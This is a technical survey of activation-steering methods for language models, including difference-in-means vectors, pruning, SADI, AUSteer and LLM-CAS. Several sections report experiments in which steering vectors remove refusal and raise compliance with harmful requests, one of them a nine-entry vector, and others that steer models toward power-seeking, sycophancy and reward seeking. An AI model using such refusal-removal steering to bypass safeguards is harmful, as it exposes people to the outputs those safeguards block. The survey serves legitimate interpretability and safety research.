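The evidence for superposition is mostly indirect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) write in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* that it comes mainly from the success of sparse autoencoders at finding interpretable directions, and that before their experiments, the case for models computing on overlapping features was purely theoretical.

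### Noise from a finite number of examples

Even if a behaviour involved only a few coordinates, a difference in means would have few exact zeros because of sampling noise. Suppose each coordinate has a variance of 1 across examples. The average of n examples has a variance of 1/n, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2/n. With 128 examples per class, the number Cheng and colleagues used for refusal, the variance is 1/64 per coordinate, a standard deviation of 0.125. Over 4,096 coordinates, the noise has an expected squared length of 4,096/64 = 64.

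If the behaviour shifts 40 coordinates by 1 each and leaves the rest unchanged, the true shift has a squared length of 40, less than that of the noise. Of the measured vector's 4,096 entries, 4,056 contain only noise, and the vector's cosine similarity with the true shift is just about 0.62.

It still works as a steering vector. A later neuron responds to a hidden state by comparing it with the neuron's key. Let the key u have length 1 and point along the true shift, so that it has the value 1/√40 in each of the 40 coordinates. Adding the measured vector v changes the neuron's reading by

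u·v = 40 · (1/√40) + u·noise ≈ 6.3 ± 0.125

The noise is longer than the signal (8 compared with 6.3), but it points in a random direction, so its component along any single key is only about 1/64 of its length. The whole signal lies along u, so for this readout the signal is about 50 times as large as the noise.

A hundred times as many examples would reduce the noise to 0.0125 per coordinate, but they would not produce a single exact zero.

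In practice, sampling noise is often a much smaller part of the vector than in this example. If two vectors come from separate samples, and each has a signal of squared length S and noise of squared length N, their expected cosine is about S/(S + N), which is 0.38 in the example. Braun and colleagues found cosines above 0.99 between vectors computed from different samples of a few hundred pairs. If those samples barely overlapped, noise made up at most about 1% of the squared length. Refusal vectors, which come from unmatched sets of prompts, may be noisier. Noise can keep small entries from being exactly zero even when it makes up little of the vector.

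### How models respond to random changes

Noise also reaches every readout unrelated to the behaviour, and there may be very many of these. There is some evidence that models damp such disturbances.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned the last token's hidden state at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B toward a chosen direction, using short passages of web text, and measured how far the hidden state near the end of the model moved. Small turns in any direction had almost no effect, but larger turns had more effect toward difference-in-means directions for wealth and gender than toward random directions.

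They then tested mixtures of two directions. If only the total size of a change mattered, an equal mixture would need the same push as either direction alone. They summarised the result with an exponent p, which is 2 in that case and higher if the model is more sensitive to the pure directions than to mixtures. The median was 2.30 for difference-in-means directions and 2.02 for random ones. It was also 2.02 for a control especially close to sampling noise, the average of 30 differences between randomly paired activations. The result held in six models.

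However, the effect is small. With an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think 2.3 is probably an underestimate, because difference-in-means directions only approximate the model's real features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and fell toward 2 as the researchers rotated away from them.

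They interpret the damping as error correction, since a model that computes with overlapping features has to suppress the false readings those features cause in one another, but they acknowledge that the model might simply have learned to be robust. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, favour an explanation like the second, in which successive layers move disturbed activations back toward regions that produce coherent text. On this account, steering has to push the hidden state out of one such region and into another. Under either explanation, the model damps mainly small changes. A high steering strength multiplies the noise along with the signal and can make the noise too large for the model to damp.

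### Removing noise with a sparse autoencoder

If part of a steering vector is noise, strengthening the rest should improve it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They converted each example's hidden state into autoencoder features. They scored each feature by taking the difference between its average activation on positive and negative examples and dividing it by a measure of how much the activation varied within each class. They then multiplied the k highest-scoring features by a factor m, converted the result back into a hidden state, and computed the steering vector as usual.

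They also added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. This is a sensible precaution because *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports earlier findings that replacing a hidden state with its autoencoder reconstruction changes the model's predictions more than adding a random error of the same size does.

For difference in means, the whole procedure reduces to one line, because converting features back into a hidden state is linear:

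new v = v + (m − 1) · Σ_j Δa_j · d_j

The sum runs over the k chosen features, d_j is a feature's direction, and Δa_j is the difference between its average activations in the two classes. The method keeps the original vector and adds a large multiple of the selected features, with m between 10 and 100, so the original noise makes up a smaller share of the total. The new vector is as dense in the residual stream as the old one.

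On Llama 3.1 8B, Zhao and colleagues measured how many more of 50 outputs per concept showed the desired behaviour with steering than without:

| Concept | Difference in means | With selected features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% |
| Corrigibility | 28% | 30% |
| Short-sighted reward seeking | 12% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% |
| Political speech | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 2% |

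Every concept improved, but a gain of six percentage points is only three outputs out of 50. The researchers tried up to 35 combinations of k and m and a range of steering strengths, and some of the gain may come from that search. When they instead amplified features outside the chosen set, success usually fell but sometimes hardly changed, perhaps because the autoencoder had split relevant information between chosen and unchosen features. The "noise" in this experiment includes any systematic difference in topic or wording between the two sets of examples, which more data would not remove.

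### Training that never rewards a zero

Vectors learned by gradient descent are dense for a different reason. Their training objectives reward a change in the output and have no term that favours zeros, so even an entry that helps very slightly moves away from zero.

The optimiser can strengthen this tendency. Cheng and colleagues trained their vectors with Adam, a form of gradient descent that divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step, nearly every entry moves by the full learning rate (0.01 or 0.04 in their search), even if that entry barely affects the result.

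Weight decay, a penalty on squared entries, wouldn't produce zeros either (Cheng and colleagues set it to 0). Suppose that without a penalty, training would set one entry to 1 and another to 0.05, and that the loss for each entry is half its squared distance from that value. A penalty of 0.1 · v²/2 on each entry v changes them to 0.91 and 0.045. A penalty of 0.1 · |v| changes them to 0.9 and exactly 0, because it pushes small entries toward zero as strongly as large ones. So a trained vector can be dense even if a sparse one would have worked just as well.

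### Redundancy

Many coordinates often carry the same information. If two coordinates always rise together when the model is about to refuse, a difference in means has a nonzero entry for both, even if later layers use only one of them.

When later layers read both, spreading the change has an advantage. Suppose that steering requires a readout w to rise by c. The shortest vector that achieves this is

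v = c · w / ‖w‖²

which has a nonzero entry wherever w does. If w weighs 100 coordinates equally, the spread-out vector is a tenth as long as one that puts the whole change into a single coordinate. Since overly long vectors ruin the text, a dense vector can be the gentler option.

Siu and colleagues found redundancy among the components that write the refusal direction. They removed the direction from the outputs of many attention blocks and feed-forward layers simultaneously, then exempted one component at a time from the removal. At first, exempting any single component made almost no difference. The components' largest entries were also in different coordinates. A sum of many such contributions tends to be spread across many coordinates, even when each one is fairly concentrated.

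### Pruning a refusal vector

One way to find out how many entries matter is to set some of them to zero and see whether the vector still works. Cheng and colleagues did this with refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared several ways of choosing which entries to keep:

- By gradient: keep the coordinates to which the later layers are most sensitive. The score is the average gradient, over ten strengths from zero to full, of the gap between the steered token's score and the unsteered token's.
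- By size: keep the largest entries.
- At random.

A fourth method, which multiplied each entry by its gradient, performed about as well as the gradient alone. Gradient-based pruning could remove about 85% of entries in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen while keeping most of the effect. Pruning by size could remove up to about 80%, and random pruning up to about 40%.

A vector of Gaussian noise would also keep most of its direction if its smallest 80% of entries were removed. The remaining 20% hold 65% of its squared length, so the pruned vector has a cosine of √0.65 ≈ 0.81 with the original. Removing 40% of the entries at random leaves 60% of the squared length and a cosine of 0.77. The two limits, 80% by size and 40% at random, therefore correspond to almost the same loss, and the 80% figure doesn't show that only a fifth of the coordinates matter.

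The results for Gemma's difference-in-means vector fit this account. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. The numbers in brackets are the squared length left after pruning, assuming Gaussian entries.

| Entries removed | Chosen by gradient | Chosen by size | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% (100%) | 80% (100%) |
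| 33% | 80% | 82% (98%) | 75% (67%) |
| 53% | 78% | 79% (91%) | 52% (47%) |
| 84% | 77% | 61% (58%) | 12% (16%) |
| 95% | 60% | 18% (28%) | 14% (5%) |
| 98% | 27% | 8% (15%) | 3% (2%) |

Pruning by size and pruning at random give nearly the same curve when compliance is plotted against the squared length remaining: 79% compliance with 91% of the squared length, 75% with 67%, 61% with 58%, 52% with 47%, and 18% with 28%. The amount of the vector that remained mattered, and there is little sign that the large entries were important for anything other than their size. If refusal had depended on 40 coordinates that stood out clearly from the noise, as in the worked example, pruning by size could have removed 99% of the entries without reducing compliance.

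If a steering vector still works after random pruning, its entries aren't necessarily redundant either. Dropping 40% of them at random weakens the push on an aligned readout by about 40%, and the vector may still work because its original strength was higher than necessary. The natural control would be to steer with the complete vector at 60% strength, but none of the four pruning methods is equivalent to that.

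### What the gradients add

The gradient results imply that the later layers' sensitivity is concentrated in fewer coordinates than the steering vector itself. The effect of steering can be modeled as a sum over coordinates, each contributing its entry times the later layers' sensitivity to it. If entries and sensitivities were both Gaussian, pruning by sensitivity would preserve the same share of the effect as pruning by size. In Gemma, it preserved far more. With 95% of entries removed, compliance was 60% when pruning by sensitivity and 18% when pruning by size.

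Cheng and colleagues computed the gradients on responses to the same JailbreakBench prompts that they used for testing, which could have inflated the method's results. But the advantage also appeared on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that they had not used to choose entries. On those requests, Gemma's compliance was 83% with 84% of the vector's entries removed, compared with 85% with the full vector.

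The most extreme result comes from Llama, where keeping only 9 of the vector's 3,072 entries gave 83% compliance on StrongREJECT, compared with 87% for the full vector. Keeping the nine largest entries instead gave 11%. The better nine-entry vector could prevent refusal but not cause it. Adding it made the model refuse fewer than 5% of harmless requests, compared with 97% for the full vector.

Changing fewer coordinates also didn't make steering less disruptive. On ordinary text, Gemma's perplexity was 12.8 without steering, 17.6 with the full vector and 20.1 with 84% of the entries removed. Llama and Qwen showed the same rise. This may be because pruning by gradient keeps the coordinates that the rest of the computation is most sensitive to and discards some entries that had been offsetting their side effects.

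The surviving entries of the difference-in-means vector overlapped with those of the two trained vectors more than chance would predict. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the three methods converge on a shared set of important dimensions. But the overlap may come more from the model than from the vectors, since all three act at the same layer and the gradients largely reflect what the later layers respond to.

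### Do the coordinate axes have a special role?

Siu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that refusal lies close to a limited set of coordinate axes. They removed refusal by subtracting each hidden state's component along the refusal direction r:

h' = h − (h·r / ‖r‖²) · r

They then computed the product h·r from only the 51–54% of coordinates where r is largest, and kept 97–101% of the effect. The restriction applied only to computing this product, and the method still subtracted all of r. Those coordinates hold 95% of r's squared length, so a direction with Gaussian entries should pass the same test.

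Two control experiments do not settle the matter. In one, the researchers used only the remaining 46–49% of coordinates, and the effect fell to between 1% and 14%. But these coordinates hold 5% of r's squared length, so they would capture little of the component along r in any coordinate system. In the other, the researchers rotated r at random and kept its largest coordinates, which reduced the effect to between 0.6% and 11%. But a randomly rotated r is a random direction, nearly at right angles to refusal, so removing it should do little even if all its coordinates were kept. A fair test would rotate the hidden states as well as r.

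### Circuits made of few neurons

A steering direction can be dense even when the mechanism behind it is sparse, because a hundred active neurons add a hundred dense value vectors to the residual stream. Its thousands of nonzero entries therefore don't show that the model's computation is spread over most of its neurons. Arora and colleagues provide the best evidence for sparse mechanisms, and their results count against the common view that superposition makes individual neurons hopeless to interpret.

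Their main test used sentence openings such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". They estimated each feed-forward neuron's contribution to the choice of verb, kept the top k neurons, and set all the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron separately at each token, were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 feed-forward neurons.

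Sparse autoencoder features did no better. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders, which Arora and colleagues attribute to counting entries of the feed-forward layer's output instead of the activations inside the layer, and to estimating contributions with a noisier method. They suggest that the choice of what to count mattered because the activation function encourages features to line up with individual neurons, while nothing comparable acts on the layer's output.

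They also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found 257 neurons that contributed substantially. The researchers picked out 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Across 50 questions of this kind, rescaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23 alone changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

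Both tasks have a single correct next word, so each neuron's contribution is relatively easy to measure. Broad behaviours such as refusal or sycophancy span many tokens and topics, and may well involve more neurons. Setting the other neurons to their average values also preserves any constant contribution they make, so the 200 neurons might not be enough if the rest were switched off completely.

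## SADI: rescaling selected activations of the current input

In *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, Wang, Yang and Peng (2025) argue that a fixed steering vector harms predictions when it conflicts with the direction of the input's activations. Their method, Semantics-Adaptive Dynamic Intervention (SADI), uses contrastive pairs only to decide which activations to change. The size of each change depends on the activation's current value.

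The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) groups SADI with other methods whose strength varies with the input. Some of these methods multiply activations by factors learned in training, whereas SADI requires no training and uses the same factor for all the activations it selects.

### Difference, mask, rescaling

SADI starts with a difference in means, D, computed from contrastive pairs as for an ordinary steering vector. The second step turns D into a mask M, which has a 1 for the K elements with the largest differences and a 0 everywhere else. When the model later processes a new input with activations A, SADI changes them to

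A' = A + δ(A ⊙ M)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and δ is the strength. A selected activation is therefore multiplied by 1 + δ, and the others stay as they are. D does not appear in this last formula. Once the mask exists, SADI discards both the size of each difference and its sign.

Here is an example with four coordinates, K = 2 and δ = 2. For comparison, the last row adds the masked difference, as in steering with a fixed vector.

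| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current activation A | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Mean difference D | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mask M | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SADI: A + δ(A ⊙ M) | 0.8 | −0.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Fixed: A + δ(D ⊙ M) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The second coordinate averages 0.6 higher in the positive examples than in the negative ones. SADI triples its current value, which is negative, and so lowers it from −0.2 to −0.6, away from the positive examples. The fixed update raises it from −0.2 to 1.0. Both methods raise the third coordinate, but SADI raises it three times as far because that activation is large on this input.

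Overall, SADI's step in the example still points toward the positive examples, because its dot product with D is 2 · (−0.2 · 0.6 + 1.5 · 0.5) = 1.26. If the third activation had been −1.5, the dot product would have been −1.74, and the step would have pointed away from the positive examples. The fixed update's dot product with D is 1.22 on every input.

SADI reliably widens the gaps between positive and negative examples. Suppose the second coordinate averages 0.3 in positive examples and −0.3 in negative ones. Tripling it moves these averages to 0.9 and −0.9, which widens the gap from 0.6 to 1.8, whereas adding a fixed vector moves both averages by the same amount and leaves the gap at 0.6. SADI thus strengthens whichever way the input already leans, which makes things worse if that is the wrong way.

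### A rule that uses the sign

AUSteer, the method proposed in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, also rescales activations, but it keeps the sign of the difference. For each coordinate, it computes the share of contrastive pairs in which the activation is higher in the positive example and the share in which it is lower. The larger share is r. AUSteer multiplies the activation by 1 + αr if higher activations are more common and by 1 − αr otherwise, where α is a global strength.

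This repairs one of SADI's errors and introduces another. Compare the direction of each method's change with the direction of the positive examples:

| Activation | Difference | SADI moves it | AUSteer moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Toward | Toward |
| Positive | Negative | Away | Toward |
| Negative | Positive | Away | Away |
| Negative | Negative | Toward | Away |

Each rule is correct in two of the four cases. A change proportional to the activation's absolute value, with the same sign as the difference, would be correct in all four.

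The update in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* preserves the sign of the activation only for the coordinates it amplifies, though the paper describes it as sign-preserving. The best values of α in the paper's experiments ranged from 8 to 100. With α = 10 and r = 0.9, the update multiplies the activation by 1 − αr = −8, which reverses its sign and makes it eight times as large.

The two methods also rank coordinates differently. SADI ranks them by the size of the mean difference. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* criticizes this because activations tend to grow with depth, which makes sizes hard to compare across layers. For example, an early coordinate might be 0.1 higher in the positive example of every pair, while a late one is 4 higher in 60% of pairs and 4 lower in the rest. The late one's mean difference is 0.8, so SADI would rank it above the early one, although it separates the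 two classes far less consistently.

### Hidden states, heads and neurons

SADI has three versions, which rescale entries of the hidden state, the outputs of attention heads, or the activations of feed-forward neurons. These versions affect the residual stream quite differently.

In the hidden-state version, K is the number of residual-stream coordinates that change. Since those coordinates have no guaranteed meaning, the selection is partly arbitrary.

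The head version is less prone to this problem when it selects whole heads, as in the experiments of *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. Selecting one head there changes 128 coordinates in Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, and 256 in Gemma 2 9B. Because all of the head's entries are multiplied by 1 + δ, the vector it adds to the residual stream gets longer but keeps its direction.

The neuron version rescales value vectors in the same way. If a neuron has activation a and value vector v, the layer adds (1 + δ)·a·v instead of a·v. A neuron with zero activation still contributes nothing, which gives this version a weak built-in gate. In Llama models, though, the activation function is smooth and few activations are exactly zero.

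The head and neuron versions of SADI could be built into the weights. Multiplying a neuron's activation by 1 + δ has the same effect as multiplying its row of V by 1 + δ, and the same holds for a head's output and the matrix that carries it into the residual stream. If SADI acts at every token, the "dynamic steering vector" of the paper's title is therefore equivalent to a fixed edit of a few weights. The added vector δ(A ⊙ M) varies with the input only in the way that any linear layer's output does.

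Increasing the strength δ has a different effect than with a fixed vector, which eventually drives all prompts to the same prediction. As δ grows in the hidden-state version, normalisation leaves only the selected coordinates, but their proportions still come from the input. In the example above, the state approaches the direction of (0, −0.2, 1.5, 0). K determines how much information about the prompt remains. With K = 1, every input's state approaches one of two directions, plus or minus the selected axis.

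### Results on models from 2023

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat. Wang and colleagues reported these averages over seven tasks:

| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 64.85 |
| CAA | Residual stream, fixed vector | 68.42 |
| SADI, hidden states | Residual stream, rescaled | 66.14 |
| SADI, neurons | Feed-forward activations, rescaled | 67.24 |
| SADI, heads | Attention-head outputs, rescaled | 70.08 |

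The version of SADI that steers attention heads beat CAA by 1.66 points, but CAA adds its fixed vector to the residual stream. When both methods act on the residual stream, CAA gained 3.57 points over the unsteered model and SADI gained 1.29. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that SADI is better because it adapts to the input. Part of the head version's advantage probably comes from steering attention heads instead of the residual stream.

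ITI is the fairer comparison for the head version because ITI adds fixed vectors to head outputs. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* repeats earlier published results for BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), COPA (choosing the likelier cause or effect) and WinoGrande (working out which noun a sentence refers back to).

| Method | BoolQ | COPA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70.52 | 70.80 | 50.91 |
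| CAA | 74.98 | 75.20 | 52.64 |
| ITI | 74.10 | 77.20 | 52.80 |
| SADI, heads | 74.35 | 78.80 | 53.04 |

On these tasks, SADI improved scores by 4.7 points on average. ITI, which adds fixed vectors to attention heads, improved them by 4.0 points, about 85% as much. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives about 50%, no method scored far above chance.

SADI lowered some of Mistral 7B's scores. Its hidden-state version also gave conflicting results on TruthfulQA, depending on whether the model chose between given answers or wrote its own. A multiple-choice score depends on the relative probabilities of a few fixed answers, while a written answer also has to stay fluent and informative over many tokens, each produced from rescaled activations.

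### What the ablation separates

SADI has two ingredients, the choice of coordinates and the rescaling. Wang and colleagues replaced each in turn on StoryCloze, a task in which the model picks the right ending for a short story:

| Variant | Score | Gain over no steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 65.06 | – |
| Fixed vector instead of rescaling | 69.42 | 4.36 |
| Rescaling with a random mask | 71.87 | 6.81 |
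| Full SADI | 79.75 | 14.69 |

The random mask gave the most surprising result in the table. Rescaling randomly chosen activations produced 46% of the full gain, more than the fixed vector did, so almost half of the improvement on this task doesn't require finding the activations that matter for it. Using the contrastive pairs to choose activations evidently helps, because the remaining 7.88 points depend on it.

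The paper's explanation is that rescaling follows the semantics of the input, while a fixed vector may work against them. This is certainly right in one narrow sense, because the dot product of SADI's change with the original activations is δ · Σ A_i² over the selected coordinates, which can't be negative for a positive δ. With a fixed vector, the dot product can be negative. But the same formula holds for a random mask, so agreement with the input can't explain the difference between a random mask and a chosen one. A change can also agree with the input without agreeing with the desired behaviour, as the second coordinate in the worked example shows.

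A different explanation fits multiple-choice tasks. The model's preference between two endings can be treated as a sum s + r, where s comes from the selected heads, r comes from everything else, and positive numbers favour the right ending. If s = 0.4 and r = −0.6, the total is −0.2 and the model picks the wrong ending. Setting δ = 2 triples s, so the total becomes 3 · 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.6 and the model picks the right one. Rescaling then helps by giving more weight to heads that are more reliable than the rest, without adding information. A fixed vector would add the same amount to the first ending's lead on every question, whichever ending was right, so in this simplified picture it could only correct a general bias toward one position. This explanation is at best partial, because later layers do more than add up their inputs.

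A second ablation points the other way on both ingredients. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* replaced parts of AUSteer's feed-forward version on Gemma 2 9B and averaged accuracy over five reasoning and mathematics tasks:

| Variant of AUSteer | Average accuracy | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 78.21 | – |
| Random choice of coordinates | 79.08 | 15% |
| Fixed vector instead of rescaling | 82.05 | 67% |
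| SADI's rule for choosing coordinates | 83.12 | 85% |
| Full AUSteer | 83.96 | 100% |

In this test, most of the gain came from the choice of coordinates, and a fixed vector kept two-thirds of the gain. AUSteer changes at most 100 activations, so a random choice is unlikely to include useful ones, which may explain part of the contrast with StoryCloze. Whether the choice of coordinates or the scaling by the current input matters more seems to depend on the task, the model and the number of activations changed. SADI's selection rule did nearly as well as AUSteer's, despite the objection that activations grow with depth.

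### The search for K and δ

SADI needs no gradients, but the best K and δ differ from task to task, so Wang and colleagues tuned both for each task. Using SADI on a new task therefore requires labelled examples both to build the mask and to choose K and δ.

Searching for the best settings can also inflate a method's score, unless the search and the test use different questions. On a test of 500 questions, the size of COPA's test set, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The best of 30 equally good settings would score about 4 points too high if their errors were independent. The inflation would be smaller in practice because all settings are tested on the same questions. The problem looks minor for AUSteer, which has a similar pair of settings. Choosing them on just 100 validation examples gave an average of 61.03 on Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 61.34 for the full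 search.

SADI requires fairly little computation. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, processing the contrastive pairs of seven tasks on Gemma 2 9B took under 15 minutes on one GPU. Answering all the test questions then took 55 minutes with SADI, 59 with ITI and 53 without steering. These times exclude the search for settings, which multiplies the computation by the number of settings tried.

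### Later tests on newer models

SADI has since become a common baseline, including for LLM-CAS. Some of these comparisons, including *Steering When Necessary* (2025), still run SADI on the older Llama 2 7B Chat. Three others use newer models.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* tested the head version on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, with the same contrastive pairs for every method. The averages are for the five reasoning and mathematics tasks:

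| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 78.21 | 78.64 |
| CAA | 81.11 | 80.63 |
| ITI | 81.17 | 80.16 |
| SADI, heads | 82.05 | 80.80 |

SADI scored higher than both older methods, but by less than a point, and by only 0.17 on Qwen. On Gemma, 78% of SADI's total gain came from one dataset, COPA, where the score rose from 77.40 to 92.40. BoolQ rose by 0.15 points and SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, by 0.33.

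The first author of the SADI paper later used it as a baseline for a different method, which takes steering vectors from a second, more expert model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertSteer*, tested medical, financial and mathematical questions. The numbers below are SADI's changes in average score compared with no steering:

| Model | Medical | Financial | Mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|
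| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.51 | +3.63 | +1.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.73 | +0.71 | −2.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.18 | +1.26 | −0.32 |

The mean change is +0.7 points. Most of the loss on Qwen came from the mathematics questions in MMLU, a four-option exam. Accuracy on them fell from 26.75% to 22.05%, below the 25% expected from guessing. CAA lost far more on mathematics, dropping 16.6 points on Llama and 12.6 on Qwen.

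*ExpertSteer* attributes the weak results of earlier methods to their reliance on knowledge already in the steered model. This limitation applies especially to SADI, which can only amplify activations the model has produced. Safety was easier to improve than knowledge. On two sets of harmful requests, SADI raised Qwen's scores from 72.8 to 76.0 and from 82.4 to 86.6, and Gemma's by similar or smaller amounts.

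### Side effects of a method that is always on

Neither of those comparisons measured what happens when SADI is set up for one behaviour and the user asks about something else. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, did measure this. They tuned each method for the strongest effect on a target behaviour, then kept the same settings for unrelated benchmarks: ARC (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). In Llama 3.1 8B, they found:

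| Method | Power-seeking, 1 to 4 | TruthfulQA, written | TruthfulQA, two options | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 72.0 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| CAA | 2.49 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| ITI | 2.59 | 66.8 | 78.6 | 29.1 | 45.2 | 20.6 |
| CAST | 2.04 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 40.5 | 55.0 | 41.8 |
| SADI, heads | 2.58 | 75.9 | 81.0 | 48.8 | 58.8 | 58.6 |

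SADI steered about as strongly as CAA and did much less damage, though it still lowered scores by 17.5 points on ARC and 16.6 on GSM8K. In Gemma 9B, SADI lowered the GSM8K score from 79.0 to 55.1 and steered less strongly than CAA on all four target behaviours.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed vectors. Luo and colleagues applied CAA at every layer and ITI at every head, although CAA normally uses one layer and ITI 48 heads, while SADI still changed only the activations selected by its mask. Some of SADI's advantage may therefore come from changing fewer activations rather than from rescaling them. The tuning also did not account for side effects, so all of these methods would do less damage at lower strengths.

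SADI improved results on both TruthfulQA formats here, whereas the hidden-state version's results conflicted. In the two-option format, the researchers assigned the answer letters at random, yet CAA's fixed vector still raised the score by 9.5 points. A fixed vector can evidently do more than correct a bias toward one position. This is evidence that the simple sum of contributions doesn't fully explain why rescaling helped on StoryCloze.

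SADI is unconditional in the terms used here, because its gate is always 1, whatever the input. Luo and colleagues class it as conditional steering, together with CAST, which adds its vector only to inputs that sufficiently resemble a stored example of the condition.

SADI changes few coordinates. The 2 to 64 whole heads selected in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* make up between 0.2% and 6% of the head-output coordinates in Llama 2 7B. The size of the change depends on the input, but the choice of heads does not, so a mask built to encourage power-seeking multiplies the same heads even when the user asks for the price of a pizza. CAST steers only when the input meets a condition, yet its scores fell more than SADI's on all three benchmarks. A condition therefore offers little protection if unrelated inputs often meet it or if the vector applied when it is met is too disruptive.

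## LLM-CAS: a trained policy that perturbs neurons

SADI multiplies the same activations by the same factor, whatever the input. In *LLM-CAS*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead trained small neural networks to choose a change for each input, such as amplifying a group of neurons, silencing it or adding random noise to it. They aimed to correct hallucinations, which are statements that are false or unsupported by the context.

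### The state and the two choices

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each result. It gradually adjusts its policy, which assigns a probability to each action given the current state, so that actions with higher rewards become more likely.

In LLM-CAS, the state has four parts:

- an embedding of the input, which is a list of numbers that summarises its meaning
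- quality scores for the model's answer without any perturbation
- the best scores reached so far on this input
- the number of attempts so far, on a normalised scale.

The agent then makes two choices. A high-level network picks a group of neurons from a fixed list, for example a "language network". For these groups, Zhang and colleagues borrowed definitions from earlier work that located task-relevant units with methods from neuroscience. A low-level network receives the state and the chosen group, and picks a type of perturbation (noise, zero or scale, among others) and a size from another fixed list. The probability of a complete action is

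π(action | s) = π_H(group | s) · π_L(type, size | s, group)

where s is the state. The policy therefore chooses from a menu. With five groups, three types and four sizes, for instance, the menu would have 60 items. Splitting the choice in two should make learning easier when the menu is long, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare their design with a single network that picks from the whole menu.

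### The reward

After each attempt, the agent compares the new answer with the unperturbed one:

reward = w_h · (H_first − H_new) + w_r · (R_new − R_first) + w_f · (F_new − F_first) + bonus

H measures hallucination, R relevance and F fluency, and the weights w set their importance. Suppose the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If a perturbation lowers hallucination from 0.8 to 0.5 and relevance from 0.9 to 0.8, and leaves fluency unchanged, these terms add up to 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. The bonus encourages the agent to explore, mainly when an attempt fails to beat the best hallucination score so far.

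A Llama 2 7B model judges written answers and provides all three scores. Zhang and colleagues hoped to limit the judge's biases by rewarding changes in the scores. This removes a constant bias, since a judge that rates every answer 0.1 too high adds 0.1 to both scores and leaves the difference unchanged. But if the judge gives higher scores to confident-sounding answers, a perturbation can still increase the reward by making an answer sound more confident. The researchers report that, in informal checks, the judge's scores correlated reasonably well with human assessments. For multiple-choice questions, the reward depends on whether the model picked the right option.

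The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far the policy moves in one update. At each level, an additional network predicts the total reward from the current state. The advantage A is the amount by which the actual result beat that prediction, and ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

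min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, making the action more than 20% likelier brings no further benefit, so one lucky attempt can't change the policy too much.

### A mask in two stages

The policy picks a group but not the individual neurons within it. A mask does that, and LLM-CAS builds it in two stages.

During training, the method learns a template for each group and layer. Every neuron i gets a weight M_i = σ(θ_i / τ), where θ_i is a trainable number, τ controls how sharply the weights separate, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises

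−(expected total reward) + λ₁ · Σ M_i + λ₀ · (number of weights above a threshold)

The two penalties favour a sparse template, but σ never reaches zero, so without a cutoff every neuron in the group would change slightly. Zhang and colleagues also don't explain how they compute the gradient of the reward. A small change in the mask usually leaves the chosen option the same, so the reward is mostly flat with sudden jumps, and ordinary gradient descent can't use it.

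For each new input, the method then multiplies the template by attribution scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributed to the current output. Integrated gradients, the technique that Zhang and colleagues give as an example, computes

attribution_i = (a_i − a_i⁰) · (average gradient for neuron i)

Here a_i is the neuron's activation, a_i⁰ is a reference value such as zero, and the average covers points on the straight line between the two sets of activations. LLM-CAS takes the absolute value, scales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by M_i.

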